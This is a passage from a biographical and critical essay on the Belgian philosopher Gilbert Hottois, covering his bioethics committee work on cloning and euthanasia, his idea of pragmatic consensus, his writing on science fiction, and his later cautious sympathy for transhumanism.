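In the 1999 Belgian opinion on human reproductive cloning, all the members agreed that, given the state of science at the time, nobody should be allowed to produce a child by cloning. They also agreed that a clone, if one were ever born, would be fully human. Beyond this, they divided into three camps and disagreed about nearly all the reasons for the ban.

One camp wanted criminal law to ban the cloning of people permanently. Its members held that sexual reproduction and the love between a man and a woman that goes with it are part of the unchanging structure of human existence. They also argued that a clone would know that other people had selected his or her genes, and could do nothing about it.

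Another group preferred a moratorium of a few years, ideally imposed by scientists on themselves. These members denied that genes fix a person's life, and pointed out that a clone would differ from the original more than identical twins differ from each other. They added that people had once predicted disaster for children conceived by IVF, but that later studies had been reassuring.

The remaining members wanted a firm legal ban but did not call it permanent. They cared less about human nature than about Belgian society as it was, in which a clone would have little chance of growing up as a person like any other. They saw no good reason to change society for a new technique.

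Hottois calls this kind of agreement pragmatic. People adopt a common rule while keeping their own reasons for it, and they can reopen the matter when new facts or arguments turn up. His model is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, whose drafters came from very different religions and philosophies and never agreed on why human beings have rights. In a 2004 text that Missa quotes, Hottois contrasts pragmatic agreement with a dogma that seeks to regulate thought as well as behaviour.

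His account of the cloning debate is not neutral. He describes the argument for a permanent ban as conservative and even reactionary, and remarks in a footnote that its conception of law would suit a theocracy. He also suggests that by recognising the clone as fully human, the members more or less contradicted the claim that cloning violates human dignity. This does not follow, since a child conceived through rape is fully human even though the rape was a violation.

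The committee agreed less about euthanasia. In 1997 it was still a crime in Belgium, though prosecutors and judges applied the law unevenly. Some members wanted to decriminalise it, arguing that people have a right to dispose of their own lives. Others wanted no change, arguing that human life has absolute value and that the right response is palliative care. Two intermediate proposals would have kept the prohibition but cleared doctors who followed a set procedure. In one, the doctor would decide with the patient after consulting a colleague. In the other, the doctor would also have to discuss the decision beforehand with the care team, the family and a person appointed by the local ethics committee.

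The last proposal attracted the most members, and Hottois says it inspired the Belgian law of 2002, though the law follows it fairly loosely. Under the law, doctors must consult a colleague and any nursing team involved, but they speak to relatives only if the patient wishes, and no ethics committee takes part.

### What an agreement can leave out

One of the sharpest criticisms of this method came from inside the Belgian committee. The members agreed almost unanimously on an opinion about fertility centres by limiting it to good medical practice. They let the centres decide whether to treat single women and same-sex couples, and did not ask whether IVF is morally legitimate. One member attached an anonymous note denouncing this omission. The objection is fair, since setting aside the main disagreement does not resolve it. In the procedure's defence, the rules did allow the member to object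 in the published opinion.

The European experts had no such habit of publishing their disagreements, and the criticism applies more strongly to them. A reader of the stem-cell opinion would learn what they recommended, but not that some of them thought the opinion allowed too much and others too little. Hottois warns that a consensus may be superficial or forced, or that members may give in because they are tired. People can also disagree lazily, he says, by listing their opinions without discussing them. His ideal lay somewhere between the two committees, with practical agreements that do not hide the reasons for dissent.

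Hottois's example of a claimed consensus that failed was the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which was supposed to express a minimum that all Europeans could accept. When the Belgian members examined it, they agreed on informed consent and privacy but disagreed about several of its bans, including those on creating embryos for research and on modifying genes that children would inherit. Hottois concluded that the minimum consensus did not exist. Belgium had not signed the convention by the time of his article.

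Pragmatic consensus is less neutral than it looks, even when everyone publishes their reasons. Hottois wants every rule to stay open to revision, but supporters of a permanent ban on cloning reject that. For them, a rule that parliament may reconsider in ten years is a defeat, even if the committee's opinion records their view. Legault had raised a related objection in 1993, that if many ethical positions are possible within the middle course, Hottois must explain what part reason plays in choosing among them or else accept cultural relativism. Hottois's later answer is mostly about procedure, which helps people argue better but doesn't establish who is right. In his article he gives the philosopher on a committee no higher standpoint than anyone else, and asks him or her to expose hidden assumptions and to play devil's advocate when the others neglect a defensible position.

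### Encyclopaedias and teaching abroad

Hottois took the same pluralist approach in two reference works. He edited *Les mots de la bioéthique* (1993) with Marie-Hélène Parizeau, a philosopher at Université Laval in Québec. With Missa he edited the much larger *Nouvelle encyclopédie de bioéthique* (2001), which has 922 pages and 250 entries by 120 contributors from several countries. The CRIB marked its publication in June 2002 with a four-day international colloquium, *Les Philosophes et la Technique*. Both works appeared in Portuguese, and the second also in Galician. Hottois and Missa later produced an encyclopaedia on transhumanism as well.

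Hottois taught abroad throughout these years. He was a visiting professor at Laval in 1987, 1989 and 1991, and at the Université de Montréal in 1990. From 1996 he taught at the university of Bouaké in Côte d'Ivoire, where Lazare Poamé was planning a symposium in his honour when Hottois died. From 1997 he visited the Universidad El Bosque in Bogotá many times. His friend Jaime Escobar Triana had invited him to another bioethics seminar there for 2019. El Bosque published Spanish translations of two of his later books, *Qu'est-ce que la bioéthique ?* (2004) and *Dignité et diversité des hommes* (2009).

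### Symbol and technology again

Alongside his work in bioethics, Hottois continued to publish general philosophy. He wrote a book on Simondon's idea of a "technical culture" in 1993 and a history of philosophy from the Renaissance to postmodernity in 1997. In 1999 he published *Essais de philosophie bioéthique et biopolitique*. The Simondon book may point to a change in his thinking, because Simondon had wanted people to make machines part of their culture, while Hottois in 1984 had denied that technology could ever have a place among symbols. The book alone does not show that Hottois had come to agree with Simondon, but by 2006 he was quoting him with approval on the freedom of researchers.

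*Entre symboles et technosciences* (1996), a collection of articles from two decades, offers better evidence. Karine Damar Singh, who reviewed it in *Gilbert Hottois, Entre symboles & technosciences* (1997), finds that Hottois recommends using both symbols and technical operations, each correcting the other, to build an ethics. In the last article he calls for a "good" symbolisation of power that would join the greatest operative power to the greatest love and treat power as creativity rather than domination. He adds that we are not gods and will not become gods, but should continue the work so that gods may one day come from the Earth.

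Damar Singh objects that Hottois had wanted to remove human beings from the centre of creation, but here puts them back as the fathers of gods. She also doubts that technical power is enough to build a better world, since people would first have to agree on what they want, and she thinks that such an agreement is the real utopia. This second objection is awkward for Hottois, whose own work involved trying to get seventy Belgians to agree.

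Hottois made the clearest correction himself, in a footnote to the 2005 article. He writes that technoscience lies outside only *traditional* symbols, and that its initial appearance of lying outside all symbols is an illusion. People respond to it with frightening stories of their own, and it also has positive images, which even its critics acknowledge when they complain of fascination and dreams. He thereby gave up the part of the 1984 opposition that made technology foreign to every kind of meaning, though he could still distinguish a conversation from a drug.

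## The Royal Academy, science fiction and transhumanism (2002 to 2019)

In 2002 Hottois published *Species Technica*, twenty-one years after writing it, in a series he directed at the Paris publisher Vrin. He added a philosophical dialogue with Missa about the novel, which he described as the result of exchanges from the summer to the winter of 2001. Missa recalls that Hottois gave him the manuscript and asked for questions, which he sent by email. They never held a sustained dialogue, and Hottois made up many of the questions printed under Missa's name.

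One question that really came from Missa was about transhumanism. The movement had grown quickly in the United States and Britain during the 1990s, and in 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association to organise it, but it was still little known in French-speaking countries. Missa briefly described the movement and asked Hottois what he thought of its positions. Hottois replied that he had not known it existed.

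This is surprising, because Hottois had used "transhuman" in his thesis 25 years earlier. He later told Boladeras that he had invented the words "transhuman", "posthuman" and "abhuman" because they suited him, and that he had not found them in the philosophical literature. He had preferred "abhuman" because the other two seemed to carry too many value judgements.

In the dialogue, he recognised many of the movement's questions as ones he had worked on since the late 1970s. He agreed with Missa that its supporters were naively optimistic. He called himself more cautious because he expected the changes to be slower and more ambivalent than they supposed, not out of fear. He declined to condemn their enthusiasm outright, and added that they might be the true idealists of tomorrow.

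Elsewhere in the dialogue he is less reserved, and calls the growth of technoscientific power emancipating. He says that people and societies will change, and that the real problem is to negotiate the changes so that they cause as little suffering as possible and give people more room to flourish. This test is more practical than his 1984 criterion, the protection of ethical sensibility, because a committee can at least discuss who will suffer from a decision.

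### Offices and the Collège de France

The Académie royale de Belgique elected Hottois a member, probably in 2003. He had already presided over the Belgian philosophical society from 1990 to 1993 and the Société pour la philosophie de la technique in Paris, which he had helped to found, from 1997 to 1999. From 1991 to 2008 he sat on the steering committee of the international federation of philosophical societies, which organises the World Congress of Philosophy, and he chaired the programme committee for the 2008 congress.

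In 2003 he was also a visiting professor at the Collège de France in Paris. The book that followed, *Philosophies des sciences, philosophies des techniques* (2004), is about why the philosophy of science and the philosophy of technology had so little to do with each other. Hottois repeats the complaint from his thesis that philosophers of science neglect technology, and traces this neglect to the influence of the philosophy of language. He blames philosophers of technology, his own colleagues, just as much for the separation between the fields.

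### Science fiction as a way of thinking

Hottois hid most of his science-fiction reading in his thesis, but late in his career he wrote about it openly. In a 2010 lecture, *De l'intérêt de la sf pour les débats autour des technosciences*, he proposed treating science fiction as a complex kind of thought experiment and as a reflection of how the public perceives science. He told Boladeras that good science fiction, read selectively, could feed philosophers' imagination, which he found "rather weak and standardised".

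Philosophers usually reduce a thought experiment to a single feature, but a novelist who imagines people living for three hundred years also has to imagine their marriages, their careers and the people who cannot afford the treatment. This makes novels richer than thought experiments, but weaker as arguments. The novelist decides how everything turns out, so a good novel can show that a future is imaginable but not that it is likely.

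In *Généalogies philosophique, politique et imaginaire de la technoscience* (2013), Hottois traces the idea of technoscience to three sources. The first is American politics, with its "technoscience agencies" and even a "technoscience presidency". The second is his own quarrel with philosophers' outdated picture of science. The third is science fiction, where he found a more forward-looking one. He then follows technoscience through the genre's history, from Mary Shelley to late twentieth-century novels.

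Two of these novels come close to Hottois's own concerns. In Bruce Sterling's *Schismatrix*, rival factions remake themselves, one through genetics and the other through machines. Hottois similarly writes in his autobiographical notes that several forms of life might one day develop from the human species. Greg Egan's *Distress* includes the Voluntary Autists, who have a partial form of autism and want surgeons to complete it instead of curing it. Hottois discusses them in connection with the definition of humanity. They are also a hard case for his 1984 criterion, since anyone who wants to protect ethical sensibility has to decide whether people may freely give up part of their capacity for closeness to others.

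The book ends by asking whether science fiction sheds any light on the future. Hottois distinguishes five views of what it can do:

- anticipate the future;
- make readers aware that there is a future to think about;
- keep an independent watch on what may be coming;
- educate people for change;
- open up possibilities.

He seems to have leaned towards the last of these. In a passage from 2017 that Missa quotes, he says that science-fiction writers do not claim to prophesy. They have described every kind of utopia and apocalypse, and this abundance leaves the future open.

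The same passage shows how far he had moved from the "cosmic wall" of his thesis, where symbols failed. He still thinks that a story can only lead readers to the threshold of the posthuman, because beyond it nothing would make the story readable. But he also writes that narrative, and therefore meaning, can reach futures however distant and strange. It is hard to hold both views without qualification, because if a story has to stop at the threshold, what lies beyond is as inaccessible to meaning as it was in 1976.

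### Official reports on human enhancement

By 2013 Hottois knew the transhumanist movement well. That August he gave a lecture in Bogotá, *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme* (2013), comparing what American and European experts had told their governments about enhancement, the use of technology to improve human capacities.

The debate had begun in earnest with a 2002 report for the US National Science Foundation, edited by the engineer Mihail Roco and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge. They argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science were converging, because everything is made of the same particles at the nanometre scale. They wanted the government to use this convergence to improve human performance, for example through direct links between brains and machines. They devoted one of the report's six divisions to national security. The report's enthusiasm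 irritated Hottois, and he noted its assumption that most psychological, social and ethical problems would have technical solutions.

He had deeper objections to a European reply of 2004 by the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann. Nordmann called for engineering *for* the mind and body instead of engineering *of* the mind and body. Europeans would use technology to improve their surroundings, and would use it on the body only for medical treatment. Hottois thought this position rested on a partly obsolete humanism that recognises history but hardly recognises evolution, and that expects people to improve only through education and better institutions. He had made much the same objection to Marxists in 1972.

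This is a little unfair to Nordmann's side. Someone can accept everything Darwin wrote and still oppose brain implants for healthy people because they are risky or would increase inequality. Hottois knew of such reasons, since he reports them from a 2009 study that German and Dutch researchers wrote for the European Parliament. The researchers warned that in a competitive society, satisfactory behaviour comes to look like a deficiency that needs treatment. Hottois respected this study more, partly because they took transhumanism seriously as a philosophy.

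Hottois comments on artificial intelligence in a footnote to the lecture. Another European report of 2004, edited by the German AI specialist Wolfgang Bibel, favoured putting intelligent networks into people's surroundings over putting devices into their bodies. Hottois doubts that this is safer. He says that altering individuals leads towards the transhuman, but that intelligent surroundings lead towards the posthuman if machines become conscious and autonomous. At the least, people risk becoming so dependent on intelligent systems that they lose their individual autonomy. He concludes that both approaches give reason to worry.

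### Is transhumanism a humanism?

In 2014 the Académie royale published Hottois's booklet *Le transhumanisme est-il un humanisme ?*, whose title recalls Sartre's lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. The Universidad El Bosque published a Spanish translation, *¿El transhumanismo es un humanismo?*, in 2016. According to Missa, Hottois answers that transhumanism can be a humanism if it recognises the importance of evolution and technoscience and does not presuppose a restrictive definition of the human.

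The Bogotá lecture suggests a further condition. Hottois calls the evolutionary outlook behind transhumanism "dangerous", because people could apply it blindly and brutally and end up with a posthuman world that is simply barbaric. He therefore speaks of transhumanism "properly understood", meaning a progressive humanism that can absorb technoscientific revolutions.

Hottois's opponents would probably reject the first condition, and with it most of his answer. Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, oversaw a 2003 report that, in Hottois's summary, celebrates human finitude from birth to death. Humanists of this kind think ageing and mortality help to make a life human, so they would consider a definition that leaves them out too loose. Hottois makes a good case that transhumanists continue one humanist tradition, which prizes freedom and self-creation, but he does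 not show that other humanists have to follow them.

He examined the origins of this tradition in another Bogotá lecture, *Visages du trans/posthumanisme à la lumière de la question de l'humanisme* (2015). He first defined transhumanism as encouraging the voluntary and indefinite enhancement of individuals' physical, cognitive and emotional capacities by material technologies. The British biologist Julian Huxley launched the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 collection of essays, though Hottois noted that it also occurs in the text of a 1951 lecture. Huxley meant it as another name for his "evolutionary humanism". Hottois's best evidence for this is the book's index, which lists pages under "transhumanism" that discuss evolutionary humanism but never use the new word.

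The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin had written about the "Transhuman" in 1950, but he believed that evolution had a direction and an end. Humanity would unite in a single consciousness and leave the material world for God. Huxley saw no such plan in nature and placed his hopes in individuals. Hottois concludes that present-day transhumanists have much more in common with Huxley than with Teilhard.

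Hottois acknowledges, however, that Huxley hardly discusses technology, and that the techniques Huxley wanted to apply to human beings were mainly educational and psychological. Transhumanists can claim Huxley as a humanist ancestor, but he had little to say about the implants and genetic changes that make transhumanism controversial.

Hottois edited the *Encyclopédie du trans/posthumanisme* (2015) with Missa and the philosopher Laurence Perbal. The three had edited *Les philosophes et le futur* (2012). The encyclopaedia's subtitle, "The human and its prefixes", covers the whole family of terms that Hottois had begun using in 1976.

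### The book of 2017

Hottois set out his position most fully in *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes* (2017). In the preface, Goffi, who had criticised the word "techno-science" in 1988, says that the book studies transhumanism in its own right and not as a symptom. Deprez (2018), in *Humain, transhumain*, calls the approach deflationary. Hottois concentrates on the best theorists and sets aside the prophetic and commercial rhetoric, which he thinks invites easy attacks.

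His main distinction is between two time scales. Transhumanists often promise radical change within decades, which Hottois thinks turns their ideas into a militant and utopian ideology. He asks readers to think in millions of years instead. In the very distant future, he writes, our descendants will differ from us as much as we differ from the life forms of the Palaeozoic, which ended some 250 million years ago. Research in the meantime is laborious and provisional, so he favours a modest and prudent transhumanism.

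In the conclusion Hottois calls "ethically conscious" anthropotechnics, the technical transformation of human beings, the best long-term bet for the species and its descendants. Missa's summary suggests this is because the human species is extremely vulnerable over such long periods, so leaving it as it is would also be a gamble. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks doing nothing is safe. But to call one bet the best, Hottois has to compare the odds, and he had always maintained that nobody can foresee where new techniques will lead. Much also depends on the transformation being "ethically conscious", since in 1984 he had feared that people might remake themselves into beings with no ethics at all.

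The book also reverses the central claim of *Le signe et la technique*. Hottois devotes part of a chapter to the British philosopher Andy Clark and describes the human being as a natural cyborg, a creature that has always extended itself with tools. Language, which he had earlier treated as technology's opposite, is now one of those tools. Deprez reports that Hottois's old complaint about traditional philosophers survives in a new form, that they are prisoners of one technology, language, which they have overdeveloped. Deprez expects this to be controversial.

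According to Deprez, Hottois repeatedly says that the questions transhumanists raise will need experiments as well as debate. He therefore writes at length about people who experiment on themselves, such as the Australian artist Stelarc, who had an ear grafted onto his forearm. Stelarc's experiment is evidence that people can live with strange bodies, but it doesn't settle whether they should.

In politics, Deprez places Hottois close to the technoprogressives, who combine wide individual freedom with concern about inequality. Deprez objects that transhumanists overlook competition. They promise that everyone may refuse enhancement, but this right means little if employers prefer enhanced candidates. Hottois had reported a partial answer in his 2013 lecture. Bostrom and his colleagues favour enhancements that are good in themselves, such as better health, over those that only help people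 outdo others, such as greater height. But many enhancements do both. A better memory is good in itself and also helps people get jobs, so Deprez's objection still holds where the pressure to enhance is likely to be greatest.

Deprez also disputes Hottois's claim that transhumanism is not a utopia. Hottois argues that transhumanists have no final state in mind, since improvement can go on indefinitely. Deprez points to Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who predicts immortal humans by 2045. The prediction sounds utopian, but it is also a clear case of the short-term thinking that Hottois rejects. Hottois treats Kurzweil separately, in a chapter on posthumanism that gives nearly forty pages to the "technological Singularity" and to Bostrom's work on superintelligence. The two men disagree about who is typical of the movement, and by 2017 Kurzweil was much better known than the philosophers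 Hottois preferred.

### Was Hottois a transhumanist?

In his eulogy, Missa writes that Hottois "must clearly be considered a transhumanist thinker", relying mainly on the sentence about the best bet. He finds the same choice in the 1976 thesis, but this evidence is weaker. Hottois recommends nothing in the closing lines on dignity, and Missa adds a "must" when he paraphrases them.

In *Gilbert Hottois et l'ontologie humaine* (2020), the hostile critic André Liboire Tsala Mbani also places the later Hottois among trans/posthumanist ideologists who put humanity in absolute peril, and calls for political regulation to protect the idea of the human. Deprez, however, notes that Hottois never declares himself a transhumanist in the 2017 book, although his sympathy is obvious.

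In 2015 Hottois defined a transhumanist as someone who encourages voluntary enhancement without a fixed limit, and he seems to fit this definition himself, given his sentence about the best bet. Readers who want to separate him from the movement can cite his reply of 2002, his irritation with the American report and his warning about barbarism. These passages show that he disliked the movement's style and feared some of its possible results, but he doesn't reject its aim in any of them.

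The label "transhumanist" fits Hottois's late work much better than his early work. He was fascinated by the transformation of humanity all his life, and came to favour it, cautiously, near the end. Missa says that he was a transhumanist philosopher from adolescence to his last breath, but this overlooks the prudence of *Le signe et la technique*.

### Last work and reception

Hottois died on 16 March 2019 after a short illness, in Anderlecht, a municipality of Brussels, according to *Gilbert Hottois (1946-2019)*, the French national library's record of his works. When he died, he was working on a study of science fiction and an intellectual autobiography. In Colombia, his friend Jaime Escobar Triana collected eight of his Bogotá lectures in a special issue of the *Revista Colombiana de Bioética*. Missa delivered his eulogy at the Académie royale on 13 June 2022.

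Vrin published the study later that year as *La science-fiction* (2022), with a preface of some forty pages by Missa. Hottois begins with the name of the genre and the part played by Hugo Gernsback, the American magazine editor who promoted it in the 1920s. He then discusses its precursors, from Lucian of Samosata's imaginary voyages in antiquity to Kepler and Voltaire, and ends with the main movements of the twentieth century. Missa says Hottois shows that trans/posthumanism is the underlying philosophy of science fiction at the turn of the millennium. But the closing part on those years is only about three pages long, so Hottois can do little more than sketch this claim.

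Hottois never finished his autobiography. In his notes for it, he considers the title *Circonstances*, because he could speak only of the contingent circumstances of his life. He writes that he had not found the solution to the riddle, and that there was no meaning, though there had been a search for one. He told himself not to present it in any other way. He then quotes Stanisław Lem as saying that people who do not understand the riddle are left with only the circumstances.
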